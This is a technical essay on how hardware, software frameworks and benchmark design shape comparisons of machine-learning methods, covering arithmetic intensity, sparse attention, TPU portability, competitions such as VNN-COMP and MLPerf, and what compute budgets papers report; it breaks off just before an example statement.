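A processor has to fetch numbers from memory before it can calculate with them. Its speed therefore has two upper limits, and the lower one applies:

speed ≤ the lesser of (peak arithmetic rate) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

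Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes memory can deliver per second. Operations per byte is the amount of arithmetic a program does for each byte it moves. *Native Sparse Attention* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) calls this ratio arithmetic intensity.

Take a GPU that can do 300 trillion operations and move 2 trillion bytes per second, which is roughly what Nvidia's A100 can do. It reaches its peak only if a program does at least 150 operations per byte. With numbers that take two bytes each, three common calculations have very different limits:

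| Calculation | Operations per byte | Highest possible speed | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying two matrices of 8,192 × 8,192 numbers | 2,731 | 300 trillion per second | 100% |
| Multiplying one such matrix by a single column of numbers | 1 | 2 trillion per second | 0.7% |
| Adding two long lists of numbers | 0.17 | 0.33 trillion per second | 0.1% |

Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations, but the GPU only has to move 6n² bytes to read both matrices and write the result. This is n/3 operations per byte, so the ratio improves as the matrices grow. In the other two calculations, the GPU uses almost every number only once.

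The speed of a language model can have different limits at different stages. During training, or when it processes a prompt, the model handles many tokens at once, so the matrices are large and arithmetic is the limit. When it generates an answer, it produces one token at a time and has to read its stored data again for each, so the limit is how fast it can read from memory.

A calculation can also run far below both limits if it doesn't fill the chip's arithmetic units. Lukyanenko (2026), in *From CUDA and JAX to TorchTPU*, measured this while moving a small puzzle-solving transformer to a Google TPU. The chip multiplied two large square matrices at 361 trillion operations per second, but ran the model's attention step, in which tokens exchange information, at only 3 trillion. The TPU multiplies matrices in tiles of 128 by 128 numbers, but the model's attention matrices were only 51 by 32,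 so by Lukyanenko's estimate they used about 2.5% of each tile's capacity.

The CPU can also limit the speed of very small calculations. Before a GPU can start an operation, software on the CPU has to prepare and launch it, which takes about the same time however small the operation is. Fernandez, Kahn and colleagues measured this overhead in *The Framework Tax* (2023). On one GPU, the language model BERT took 13.6 milliseconds to process a text of 128 tokens and 13.4 milliseconds to process four such texts together. A version of BERT with layers twice as wide also took 13.4 milliseconds for one text. The additional arithmetic added no time because the GPU had been waiting for the CPU. A faster GPU doesn't help here. BERT processed single texts more slowly on an A100 than on the older V100, although the A100's peak rate is 2.75 times as high.

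This overhead can cancel out an improvement in a method. The Funnel Transformer progressively shortens its input, so it needs 42% fewer multiply-and-add operations than BERT for similar accuracy, and it trains 33% faster. But the layers that shorten the input add operations to launch, and the trained model processes text more slowly than BERT with both small and large batches. On the same GPU, the Funnel Transformer would therefore beat BERT in a benchmark of training time but lose in one of response time.

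### How a method with 90% fewer operations can take twice as long

The time a calculation takes is the number of operations divided by the speed. Suppose a dense method, which calculates with every number in its matrices, needs 1,000 trillion operations and runs at 200 trillion per second, so it takes 5 seconds. Suppose a sparse method skips 90% of those operations, leaving 100 trillion, but runs at 10 trillion per second. It takes 10 seconds, twice as long as the dense method.

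More generally:

sparse time / dense time = (share of the operations) / (share of the dense rate) = 0.10 / 0.05 = 2

The sparse method has to reach at least 10% of the dense rate to break even.

A rate as low as 5% is plausible if the numbers the method needs are scattered across memory. For example, if the memory delivers data in 32-byte blocks and the method needs only one two-byte number from each, it uses a sixteenth of what it fetches, so its useful bandwidth falls to about 6% of the maximum.

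The sparse method's share of the dense rate depends on the processor and on the code, so the winner does too. These shares are invented:

| Where the methods run | Sparse method's share of the dense rate | Sparse time / dense time | Faster method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU, simple code | 5% | 2 | Dense |
| Same GPU, code written for sparse data | 20% | 0.5 | Sparse |
| One CPU core | 60% | 0.17 | Sparse |

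In a benchmark with a one-hour limit, the sparse method would complete half as many training steps as the dense method on the GPU with simple code, and six times as many on the CPU core. A limit in FLOPs would give it ten times as many steps in all three cases.

### The Grand Illusion

*The Grand Illusion* (Mince, Dinh, Hooker and colleagues, 2023) measured how well machine-learning software moves from one type of chip to another. It tested functions from the three main frameworks, PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, on an Nvidia T4 GPU and a Google v3-8 TPU.

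They wanted to cover unusual functions as well as popular ones, since new research may need either. They ranked each framework's functions by how often they appeared in a large collection of public Python code, and took the 20 most common, plus five random ones from each tenth of the ranking. After removing duplicates and functions they couldn't test, they had 63 from PyTorch, 65 from TensorFlow and 63 from JAX. They used the frameworks' own tests where possible and ran each test three times on each chip.

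| | PyTorch | TensorFlow | JAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed wholly or partly on the GPU | 8% | 22% | 2% |
| Failed wholly or partly on the TPU | 44% | 29% | 3% |
| Functions with comparable times on both | 43 | 51 | 61 |
| Of these, slower on the TPU | 100% | 96% | 8% |

A partial failure means that some of a function's tests failed. Of PyTorch's 20 most common functions, 46% failed on the TPU, about the same as in the whole sample. Of the PyTorch functions that worked on both chips, 81.4% were more than 10 times slower on the TPU, while 91.8% of the JAX functions were faster there. Google developed JAX with TPUs in mind, whereas PyTorch supported them through a separate add-on.

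The strongest result is that JAX ran faster on the TPU than on the T4, while PyTorch ran slower. The TPU is much more powerful, which could explain JAX's speedup but not PyTorch's slowdown, so the software must have made much of the difference. A researcher with a PyTorch program and access only to TPUs could easily have concluded that an idea was too slow when the problem was the framework.

The sizes of the slowdowns are less informative. PyTorch's sorting function argsort took 0.16 milliseconds on the GPU and 948 on the TPU, about 6,000 times as long. Most of the TPU time was probably compilation, because the TPU software compiles a program for each new input size. A long training run would need to do this only once. Mince and colleagues point out that their functions finish quickly, unlike a typical training job. Conv2d, a basic operation in image networks that has more work to do, was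 only 1.5 times slower on the TPU.

The 44% failure rate is based on 63 functions, so its margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way. About a fifth of the PyTorch and TensorFlow failures on the TPU occurred because its lower numerical precision made results miss the tests' tolerances. Many neural networks would be unaffected by the lower precision. The study also compared functions, not complete methods, so it doesn't show how often a change of chip would reverse a benchmark's ranking.

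### What has changed since 2023

The PyTorch result is now out of date. The study tested PyTorch/XLA, an add-on that required changes to a program's source code, compiled slowly and did not support PyTorch's normal way of running operations one at a time. *Introducing TorchTPU* (Simpson, 2026) lists these faults and presents the add-on's successor, TorchTPU, a joint project of Google and Meta. Google released the code on 20 October 2026, and according to PyTorch's documentation, TorchTPU will replace PyTorch/XLA. At about the same time, Amazon released a public test version of TorchNeuron for its own Trainium chips (EconoTimes, *Google Open-Sources TorchTPU to Expand PyTorch Access to Its AI Chips*, 2026).

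TorchTPU supports about 450 of PyTorch's basic operations. Its developers also checked that the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, run on it without special preparation. This is a large improvement, but popular models mostly use the same few designs, so the check is little evidence that unusual ones will run. The 2023 study deliberately included rarely used functions, so testing the same 63 PyTorch functions on TorchTPU would show much better how much of the problem remains.

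A program that runs on a new chip may still run slowly. Simpson notes that changing a program's target from GPU to TPU isn't enough for peak speed, because the model's dimensions may suit a GPU better. In *TorchTPU*, Google engineers Basile, Ko and colleagues (2026) point out that many models use attention heads with 64 numbers per token, while current TPUs multiply matrices most efficiently with 128 or 256. Somebody who chose 64 because it worked well on a GPU has adapted the model to that GPU, perhaps without knowing it.

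Lukyanenko's puzzle solver shows how much rewriting code can matter. One pass through the training data took 142.7 seconds on an A100, while the first working version on four TPU chips took 234.8 seconds. Turning on a setting that combines small operations cut the TPU time to 176.5 seconds, and also rewriting the attention step cut it to 132. In a benchmark with a one-hour limit, the same method on the same TPU chips would have finished 15 passes with the first version and 27 with the last.

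The solver's search program improved even more. Its first TorchTPU version was 5.7 times slower than an existing JAX version on the same eight-chip machine, and its final version was 25% faster than the JAX one. Both found solutions of the same total length for six test puzzles. These results come from one small model, but they show that a large gap between two programs can disappear without any change in the hardware.

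AI coding agents did the programming and most of the detailed performance analysis in this project, while Lukyanenko decided what to port and measure. If agents can do this reliably for other methods, adapting an unusual idea to a chip will take much less effort, and software will be less of an obstacle than it was in 2020. Some obstacles remain in the chip's design. For example, TorchTPU still works best when all input sizes are fixed in advance, and methods whose intermediate results vary in size can cause repeated compilation.

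### Designing a method around the chip

Some researchers avoid the problem by designing a method for the hardware from the start, as some have done with sparse attention. In ordinary attention, a model compares each token with every earlier token, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Sparse attention compares each token with only a few others, but many versions save far less time than the reduction in arithmetic suggests.

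Sparse attention reduces arithmetic by using only selected tokens, but it can reduce memory traffic much less. One reason is that the selected tokens are scattered around memory. Another is that modern models often let a group of attention heads, which each look for different relationships in the text, share the same stored data. If 16 heads each choose 1,000 tokens independently, the GPU may have to load up to 16,000 tokens for the group.

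Yuan and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepSeek, designed Native Sparse Attention to avoid both problems. For each new token, it combines three sources:

- summaries of short overlapping stretches of the earlier text
- the 16 blocks of 64 neighbouring tokens that seem most relevant
- the most recent 512 tokens

Neighbouring tokens are stored next to each other in memory, so the GPU can read a whole block efficiently. All heads in a group use the same blocks, so the GPU loads each block only once per group.

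On a machine with A100 GPUs and texts of about 64,000 tokens, the new attention was measured to be 9 times as fast as full attention when processing text and 6 times as fast in the backward pass of training, which calculates how to adjust the parameters. The paper's 11.6-fold speedup for writing text is an estimate, based on reading the equivalent of 5,632 tokens instead of 65,536.

Restricting attention to blocks doesn't seem to have made the model worse. A 27-billion-parameter model with this restriction averaged 0.456 across nine general benchmarks, compared with 0.443 for the same model with full attention. This is encouraging for hardware-friendly design, although it comes from a single pair of models.

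Sparse attention speeds up a whole model less than it speeds up the attention layers, because the other parts don't get any faster. *Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention* (2026) measured this with prompts of 256,000 to 1 million tokens. The layers that had used full attention processed the prompt about 4 times as fast, but the whole model was only 1.5 to 2 times as fast. The method lets each token attend to about a sixteenth of the text, so someone who counted only the saved comparisons might have expected a 16-fold gain.

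Sparse attention may not have to work in blocks. *Inference Time Context Sparsity* (2026) reports H100 GPU tests of a method that chooses tokens more freely. With 100 times fewer tokens to attend to, it was 4.17 times as fast as full attention when each head had its own stored data and 2.81 times as fast when heads shared it, including the time spent choosing tokens. That is 3–4% of the speedup the token count suggests, close to the 5% in the invented example. The method was still faster than full attention because it skipped 99% of the tokens rather than 90%.

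### Why a new chip can change the winner

Chip makers don't improve every part of a chip equally. The *FlashAttention* programs calculate ordinary full attention, which consists of two matrix multiplications with an exponential in between. According to *FlashAttention-4*, Nvidia's B200 multiplies matrices 2.25 times as fast as the older H100, but has the same number of units for calculating exponentials and the same bandwidth in the small, fast memory next to them.

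Suppose two methods each take 60 minutes on an H100. One spends all its time multiplying matrices. The other spends half its time multiplying matrices and half computing exponentials, with no overlap between the two. A B200 multiplies matrices faster but computes exponentials at about the same speed, so the first method now wins, taking about 27 minutes while the second takes about 43.

Popular methods often get new code for a new chip. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) reorganised attention for the B200 so that different parts of the chip work at the same time. The program reaches up to 71% of the chip's peak rate. It is up to 1.3 times as fast as Nvidia's own program and up to 2.7 times as fast as one written in Triton, a simpler language for GPU programs. Six months later, *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) used 4-bit numbers, which the B200's generation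 of chips multiplies much faster. The speedup was at most 2.13 times, because the work between the multiplications became the bottleneck and smaller numbers don't speed it up.

A new method rarely gets this much attention from expert programmers. If its inventors write it in Triton and compare it with the fastest available version of full attention, code quality may account for a factor of up to 2.7 in the result. Yuan and colleagues avoided this by comparing two Triton programs, which is the right comparison for judging the idea. However, somebody who already uses a faster version of full attention should expect a smaller gain than ninefold.

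### Do fixed resources reduce the hardware lottery?

Aldeia and colleagues claim that fixed resources can help mitigate the hardware lottery. They base this partly on SRBench's limits on memory, cores and time. Aldeia explains that the benchmark also packages each method as a Docker image, a file that contains the program and everything it needs, so that later runs use the same software.

These rules stop a team from winning by renting a bigger machine, and they stop newer software from changing the result of a rerun. But ideas can differ just as much in how well they suit the hardware when everyone has the same machine.

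Suppose a benchmark in 1995 had given every image-recognition method the same CPU core, the same memory and one hour. Deep networks would probably have lost for the reason Hooker describes, which is that the available hardware suited them poorly. Fixing the resources would have made this unfair result easier to reproduce.

The organiser's choice of machine also determines the winner in the example of the invented sparse method. The dense method wins on the GPU with simple code and the sparse method wins on the CPU core, even though each benchmark treats both methods identically.

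SRBench's one-core rule favours methods that can't spread their work over several cores, because it removes the speedup that other methods would get on an ordinary eight-core computer. Suppose one method can spread 90% of its work over several cores and another can't spread any. Going from one core to eight would make the first method 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/8) = 4.7 times as fast and leave the second unchanged. The rule does have a good reason, which is to stop methods from taking more processor time than others.

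A fixed machine can also influence which methods people develop. Fernandez and colleagues describe earlier work in which automated searches for fast neural networks tended to find wide ones when they measured speed on GPUs and deep ones when they measured it on CPUs. Developers who repeatedly test on one benchmark's machine could likewise come to favor methods that suit that machine, without intending to.

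The benefits of a fixed machine also disappear when later papers copy old results, as *Random Symbolic Boosting* did. The old and new machines both had Intel processors of the same generation, so they probably differed mostly in speed. If a future paper runs a new method on a GPU and copies the same CPU results, the methods will also differ in how well they fit their hardware.

So I'd accept only a weaker version of the claim, which is that fixing resources keeps hardware differences between runs from being mistaken for differences between methods, and lets readers know which machine the ranking applies to.

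Aldeia and colleagues ran everything on one cluster, so their results can't show how much the ranking depends on it. Repeating part of the benchmark with eight cores per run would test this directly. With the settings already chosen, five repetitions of the 21 CPU methods on all 24 datasets would take at most 2,520 hours, or about 20,000 core-hours. If the ranking stayed the same, the one-core rule would matter less than it seems to. The new ranking would be more useful than the old one to readers with ordinary computers if parallel methods such as PySR moved up.

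## Comparing methods that need different hardware

Aldeia and colleagues gave all 25 methods in SRBench the same number of hours, but four methods also had a GPU, while the other 21 had only a CPU core. A GPU can do hundreds of times as much arithmetic in an hour as a single core, so those four methods had far more compute available.

Unequal hardware doesn't undermine every result. Brush, GP-GOMEA and GPZGD had only one core each, yet they got some of the best scores on one of the benchmark's two groups of datasets. Extra hardware can't explain why a method with less of it won, but further down the ranking it could explain why a GPU method finished ahead of a CPU method.

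Aldeia and colleagues also report that the GPU methods used about as much energy as the CPU methods. However, their estimate relies on CPU and memory activity, which suggests that it leaves out the GPU's own power. If so, it is a poor measure of the energy the GPU methods used, and the similar figures are little evidence that the imbalance was small. The estimate also covers only three of the four GPU methods, because uDSR was incompatible with the measuring software.

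### Is hardware fit part of a method's merit?

One argument for measuring speed on real machines is that a company searching a billion images has to buy machines and electricity, so a method that needs less of both is better for it, whatever the reason. Another is that no alternative is neutral. Every machine-independent unit also favours some methods, and nobody can run a benchmark on an imaginary machine that suits all methods equally. A third is that a good fit with the hardware can come from skill rather than luck. Native Sparse Attention, for example, presents a method designed around how GPUs read memory, and that skill is worth rewarding.

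The argument against counting a method's fit with existing hardware is that this fit largely reflects past investment. Matrix multiplication is fast because companies have spent years and a lot of money on chips and software for it, while a new method may have had a few months of one student's programming. If the new method takes three times as long, some of that gap is due to the difference in spending. Using the result to decide where to spend next widens the gap, because the next chip is also designed for the popular method. According to Hooker, neural networks were at this disadvantage for decades.

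The two positions are often about different questions. Suppose a sparse method takes twice as long as a dense one on every GPU available to rent. Someone who must train a model this month should use the dense method. A funder deciding whether to pay for better sparse code needs to know how fast the sparse method would be with that code, which the same measurement can't show.

Advising users and evaluating ideas still conflict when one leaderboard serves both purposes. Reviewers and funders are likely to treat a high rank as evidence for the idea, even if the organiser only meant to advise users. People also disagree about whether a slow idea should demonstrate competitive speed before it gets support, or needs support before it can demonstrate anything. No benchmark can settle that, because the answer depends on future chips and software. But a benchmark can help distinguish a slow program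 that a month's work would fix from a calculation whose steps must run one after another, which would be slow on any likely chip.

### When equal time and equal money give opposite winners

The prices, power figures and scores in this example are invented. A CPU core costs $0.05 an hour and draws 10 watts, and a machine with a GPU costs $2 an hour and draws 300 watts. A method that runs on one core scores 80% after an hour and gains 2.5 points each time its running time doubles. A neural method scores 88% after an hour on the GPU machine.

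| Budget for each method | CPU method | Neural method | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80.0% (1 core-hour, $0.05) | 88% (1 hour, $2) | Neural |
| $2 | 93.3% (40 core-hours) | 88% (1 hour) | CPU |
| 0.3 kWh | 92.3% (30 core-hours) | 88% (1 hour) | CPU |

The CPU method needs about 9.2 core-hours to match the neural method. It is therefore cheaper only while the GPU machine costs more than $0.46 per hour, which is 9.2 times the hourly price of a core. At $0.40 per hour, the neural method would be cheaper as well as faster.

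Equal spending also means the CPU method runs for 40 hours, unless it can spread its work over 40 cores. An organiser who wants results within a day has to limit both money and time, and the CPU method's score then depends on how well it uses several cores.

### The available designs

| Design | What it keeps equal | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Separate hardware tracks | The machine within each track | Readers know which kind of machine they will use |
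| Equal price | The rent or the total bill | Readers pay similar prices |
| Equal energy | Electricity | Electricity matters more than the price of the machine |
| Several machine types | Each machine in turn | The chosen machines resemble the readers' own |
| Weight classes | The rough size or power of the machine | Differences within a class are small enough to ignore |
| Fixed model | The model and how it trains | Readers are choosing a machine or its software |
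| Free model | The task and the target quality | Readers want the best combination, whichever part made it good |

### Tracks, cost and energy in one competition

A 2021 competition used several of these designs at once. *Results of the NeurIPS'21 Challenge on Billion-Scale Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (Simhadri, Williams and colleagues, 2022) describes the task, which was to find the items most similar to a query in a collection of a billion. Two tracks had fixed machines with 64 GB of memory, too little to hold any of the datasets (100 to 800 GB). One of these tracks also provided a 1 TB solid-state disk. A third track allowed any hardware.

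On the BIGANN image dataset, the organisers' baseline found 63% of the true nearest neighbours in the track without the disk and 95% in the track with it. The disk may not be the only reason for the gap, because entries had to answer 10,000 queries per second on 32 virtual cores without the disk, but only 1,500 on 8 cores with it. Separate tracks give a fair ranking within each track but usually reveal little about the difference between them. The SAT Competition, for programs that solve logic problems, still uses this approach in 2026, with separate parallel and cloud tracks (*Parallel and Cloud Track Submissions*).

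The any-hardware track had separate leaderboards for accuracy, speed, energy and cost. An Nvidia entry run on a machine with eight A100 GPUs won the speed leaderboard, and an Intel entry that used the company's Optane memory won the other three. On the four datasets where both competed, the Nvidia entry answered 2.2 to 5.3 times as many queries per second as Intel's. The organisers named the two companies joint winners and did not combine the leaderboards.

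Cost was the price of enough machines to answer 100,000 queries per second, plus four years of electricity. Because this formula counts whole machines, it can exaggerate small differences. Another Nvidia entry answered 109,745 queries per second on one dataset and 91,701 on a second, so it needed one machine for the first and two for the second. The 16% drop in speed doubled the cost.

The formula also gave Nvidia's fastest entry no credit for speed beyond 100,000 queries per second. Intel's entry would probably still have won on cost at higher demand, because Nvidia's machine cost nine to ten times as much as Intel's but was faster by a smaller factor.

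The energy result is less certain. Each entry used less energy on two of the four shared datasets, Intel's by 2% and 8% and Nvidia's by 34% and 53%. Intel's entry also competed on a fifth dataset that Nvidia's fastest entry skipped, which may have decided the ranking.

### Equal price in VNN-COMP

VNN-COMP is a yearly competition for programs that verify neural networks. Such a program tries to prove that a network has a stated property, for example that small changes to an image never change its label, or to find a counterexample. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, explain that each team chose one of three Amazon machines, which the organisers treat as equal in cost:

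| Machine | Virtual cores | Memory | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| p3.2xlarge | 8 | 61 GB | V100 with 16 GB |
| m5.16xlarge | 64 | 256 GB | None |
| g5.8xlarge | 32 | 128 GB | A10G with 24 GB |

The other main rules in 2025 were:

- Whoever proposes a benchmark sets a time limit for each problem in it, and these limits may add up to at most six hours per benchmark.
- The organisers measure each program's start-up time on tiny networks and adjust its time limits accordingly.
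- A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one costs 150, and a timeout, error or "unknown" earns nothing.
- The best program on each benchmark gets 100 points and the others get a proportional share, so every benchmark counts equally.
- Speed within the time limit earns no bonus, unlike in earlier years.

Four of the seven programs in the final ranking used the g5 machine and came first, second, fourth and fifth. The other three used the m5 and came third, sixth and seventh. No team chose the p3. Each program ran only on the machine its team had picked, so these results don't show that GPUs are better for verification.

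A team's choice of machine is part of its entry. The fifth-placed program, NNV, ran on the g5 although only one of its techniques uses a GPU, so it had half the cores it could have had on the m5. PyRAT, which can use a GPU, came third without one. Offering machines at equal prices lets teams make these decisions themselves, which seems fairer than having an organiser guess what suits each method. Equal pricing helps less with a method that can use only one core, because the other 63 cores of a 64-core machine are wasted.

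Letting teams use different processors caused an unexpected problem. In *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, Wu (2025) told participants that some counterexamples were valid on one type of hardware but not on another. The organisers therefore scored the competition twice, once with no numerical tolerance and once with a small one. NNV and the sixth-placed program, nnenum, swap places under Kaulen and colleagues' alternative scoring.

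*VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) announced procedures similar to those of recent years. Teams could again choose a CPU, GPU or balanced machine, according to the VNN-COMP website.

### Several machines and weight classes

An organiser can also run every method on several kinds of machine and publish all the rankings. *Empirical Algorithmics* (Prefect and Prosser, 2014) shows why this is worth the extra computing. It compares two algorithms, MCSa and BBMC, that find the largest group of points in a network that are all connected to each other. Both take the same search steps, but BBMC stores groups of points as strings of bits, so the processor can handle many points in one operation.

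On a server with Intel Xeon processors, MCSa took 1,098 seconds on 21 test problems and BBMC took 539. On a machine with a small Intel Atom processor, MCSa took 4,202 seconds on the same problems and BBMC took 5,622. A benchmark on either machine alone would have shown a clear winner, but a different one on each, while the two methods would have tied under a budget measured in search steps.

Researchers in this field often avoid such reruns by rescaling published times with a standard test program. Under this method, times from the Atom machine are halved to make them comparable with times from the Xeon server. BBMC's 5,622 seconds on the Atom would become 2,811, which is 2.6 times MCSa's 1,098 seconds on the server. But when both ran on the server, BBMC was twice as fast as MCSa.

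When machines differ enormously in size, it is impossible to run every method on all of them. *Benchmarking TinyML Systems* (Banbury, Reddi and colleagues, 2020) discusses devices that run machine learning on about a milliwatt of power, such as sensors that listen for a spoken command. They can use up to 10,000 times less power than the systems in existing benchmarks and may have only a few hundred kilobytes of memory, so ordinary test models don't fit. These devices therefore got a separate benchmark with small models. Organisers can similarly group machines into classes by power, memory or price, but entrants then have a reason to build up to the limit of their class.

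### MLPerf's closed and open divisions

MLPerf Training, the industry benchmark of time to a target quality, has two divisions with different rules about the model. Mattson, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *MLPerf Training Benchmark*, set out the original definitions:

| | Closed division | Open division |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset and quality measure | Same as the reference program | Same as the reference program |
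| Model | Mathematically identical to the reference | Free |
| Optimiser and training schedule | Equivalent to the reference | Free |
| Data processing | Equivalent to the reference | May use different data augmentation |
| Hyperparameters | Only listed ones may change, such as batch size | No such restriction |

Entrants in the closed division may rewrite the reference program in another framework. The current summaries keep the closed and open divisions. MLCommons' *MLPerf Training Benchmark Suite Results* describes the closed division as requiring the same model and optimiser, and the open division as allowing "any ML approach that can reach the target quality". A later page, MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, is worded more generally and mentions the model but not the optimiser. Both defer to a separate rules document.

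The closed division compares machines and software, so it can't show which training method is better. The open division allows new methods, but a win there may come from the method, the machine or the fit between them. AlgoPerf fixes the machine and lets the training algorithm vary, so it is closer to what someone choosing a method needs.

Neither division requires machines of equal size. In the round that MLCommons released in June 2026, Nebius, a cloud company, trained the language model Llama 3.1 8B in 72.01 minutes on 8 GPUs. Nvidia reports 4.46 minutes on 1,024 GPUs. Nvidia's run was about 16 times as fast but used 128 times as many GPUs, so it took about eight times as many GPU-minutes. The comparison is approximate because the GPUs were different models.

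Mattson and colleagues considered scaling results by cost or power but concluded that no common measure worked for rented, purchased and prototype machines. MLPerf therefore lists the number of processors next to each reported time, so that readers can scale the results themselves.

### Separating a method from its implementation

None of these designs shows whether a method lost because of its idea or its code. *Methodology of Algorithm Engineering* (2023) warns that implementation choices can change performance by orders of magnitude, and cites a study by Kriegel and colleagues that compared different implementations of the same algorithms.

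An organiser can start by profiling each program, which means recording how long every operation takes and how long the processor waits. The next step is to work out the shortest time that the hardware's peak arithmetic rate and memory bandwidth would allow for each operation. Here is an invented profile of a one-hour GPU run:

| Part of the run | Measured time | Shortest possible time |
|---|---|---|
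| Multiplying matrices | 20 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Collecting scattered data | 25 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Waiting for the CPU | 15 minutes | 0 minutes |
| Total | 60 minutes | 22 minutes |

Better code for the same operations can't make the slow method match a rival that takes 20 minutes on the same GPU, but it might match one that takes 30. Real programs rarely reach the limit, though, and the expertly written *FlashAttention-4* got to only 71% of its chip's peak rate. At 71% of the limiting speed throughout, the slow method would take about 31 minutes, slightly longer than the 30-minute rival. A rewrite can also raise the limiting speed by keeping intermediate results on the chip, which leaves fewer bytes to fetch.

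A more direct test is to rewrite both methods in the same framework, with similar effort, and run them on the same machine. Suppose one method originally takes three times as long as the other, but only twice as long after the rewrite. The original code then accounts for a factor of 1.5, and the remaining factor of 2 comes from the method and its fit to the hardware. Repeating the test on another type of machine helps separate the effect of the method from that of its fit to the hardware.

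Writing both programs in the same language is not enough to make their results comparable, though *On the Fair Comparison of Optimization Algorithms in Different Machines* (2023) argues that it should be. The paper itself lists compiler settings and the programmer's skill among the factors that change running time, and Prefect and Prosser's two algorithms swapped ranks between machines even though both were in Java. A shared framework may also have fast code for one method's operations and not for the other's, as PyTorch did for one of AlgoPerf's speech models.

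Banbury and colleagues discuss a similar choice for small devices. Hand-written code usually gives the best results, but outsiders can't easily tell which optimisations produced them. An interpreter that runs every model with the same routines is slightly slower, but makes the model's own effect easier to see.

Testing several independent programs for each idea gives better evidence than testing one, provided the test conditions stay the same. *The Implementation Lottery* (2026), a study of automated research, evaluated programs from two processes called Bounded and Agentic. On one dataset, 42 of the 68 Bounded programs and 38 of the 68 Agentic programs originally finished. In a repeat evaluation with six programs training at a time, 54 Bounded and 55 Agentic programs finished. The load on the machine had made many working programs look like failures and had affected which process seemed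 more reliable.

Results on the same hardware can also improve over time as software improves. Between MLPerf's first two rounds, six months apart, the fastest results on 16 chips improved by an average factor of 1.3, although the hardware had not changed and several quality targets had risen. Mattson and colleagues attribute some of this improvement to rule changes and much of it to better software. A new method that trails an established one by 30% could therefore need only a few months of programming to catch up.

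## Reporting the budget and reading a reported result

A reader who sees only two scores can't tell whether the higher one comes from a better method or more compute. Suppose method A scores 84% after four hours on eight cores, and method B scores 82% after one hour on one core. A used 32 times as many core-hours, so its lead may come only from the extra compute.

For AI agents, missing information can make it impossible to reconcile two scores for the same model. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) describes two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points. The scores came from different scaffolds, and the official scaffold had changed in the meantime. After an afternoon of reading, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still didn't know which score to cite.

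### Objections to reporting

Most of the reporting takes little work if the harness records the figures automatically. Zhang and Zhao point out that reporting the actual running time takes one extra column in a table. Reporting takes a lot of work when nobody kept records during the experiment. CVPR, a large computer-vision conference, introduced a compulsory compute form for its 2026 submissions, but three weeks before the deadline it acknowledged that some authors might not have time to gather the data. Repeated runs and tests at a second budget take a lot of compute, but a team that can't do them can still state that it ran everything once.

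Companies may also worry about revealing trade secrets, such as how much computing they used to train a model. But most of a budget statement concerns the test, and a time or memory limit reveals little about training. A company can also state how many configurations it tried without describing them. CVPR addresses this concern by showing its forms only to a separate committee, not to reviewers. The forms can be used to compile statistics about the field, and CVPR announced a compute report in October 2026. But confidential forms don't help a reader judge a particular result.

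Reporting the budget doesn't make a comparison fair. If one method had 100 tuning trials and its rival had one, disclosing this lets readers discount the comparison but leaves it just as unfair. A completed checklist can also be false. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) points out that somebody who fabricated results could fill one in as easily as an honest author. Publishing the record of every run makes fabrication harder and lets outsiders recalculate the figures. Orcetra's overruns, for example, were visible in its logs but not in its scores.

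### What to report

| Item | What to state | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal and realised budget | The limit per run, and the typical and longest use by each method | Some methods overrun the limit and others stop early |
| Hardware | Processor type, number of cores or GPUs, memory | A faster machine does more work in an hour |
| Software | Versions of the main programs, and the exact container image | An update can change both speed and results |
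| Guaranteed allocation and hard limit | Both figures for each task | The headroom between them can change the score |
| Enforcement method | What stops a run, when, and what happens to its result | A method that has to stop itself may not do so |
| Tuning compute | Number of trials and total compute for every method, including baselines | A lead may come from more careful tuning |
| Failures | Number and cause for each method, and the scoring rule | Leaving failures out favours unreliable methods |
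| Node assignment | The rule for assigning runs, and the node each run used | One method may have had slower nodes |
| Repeats | Number of runs, what varied between them, and whether the score is a mean or a maximum | Readers can't judge a small lead without this |
| A second budget | Scores at a shorter or longer limit | The winner may change |

Zhang and Zhao list the realised budget first on their checklist. They write that if the median times of two systems differ by more than a few per cent, the comparison is between different amounts of compute.

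A container image needs an exact identifier because a team can replace the contents of an image labelled "latest" without changing the label. A digest, a code calculated from the contents, changes whenever the contents change.

A report on a test of an AI agent should also include the scaffold's version, the agent's instructions and tools, the stopping rule, the model's sampling settings and the number of tokens, according to Moghadasi and Ghaderi. They ask for the date of the run as well, because a provider can change the model behind a name without telling anyone.

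Zhang and Zhao recommend reporting how many candidate models a search evaluated, too. Readers can use this number to estimate how much a system could gain by picking its luckiest test score. If a test set has m rows and a typical candidate has accuracy p, the standard error of one score is σ = √(p(1 − p)/m). The best of K equally good candidates then beats the average by at most about

σ × √(2 ln K)

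With 6,000 rows, 75% accuracy and 40 candidates, σ is 0.56 points and the bound is about 1.5 points. The real effect of selection is usually smaller. In Zhang and Zhao's experiments, the bound was about 1.3 points, roughly five times the gain they measured. All the candidates were scored on the same rows, so an easy set raised every score without favoring any candidate. The formula is therefore useful mainly as a warning that a margin below the bound could come from selection.

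### An example statement

Here is a complete statement for an invented comparison:

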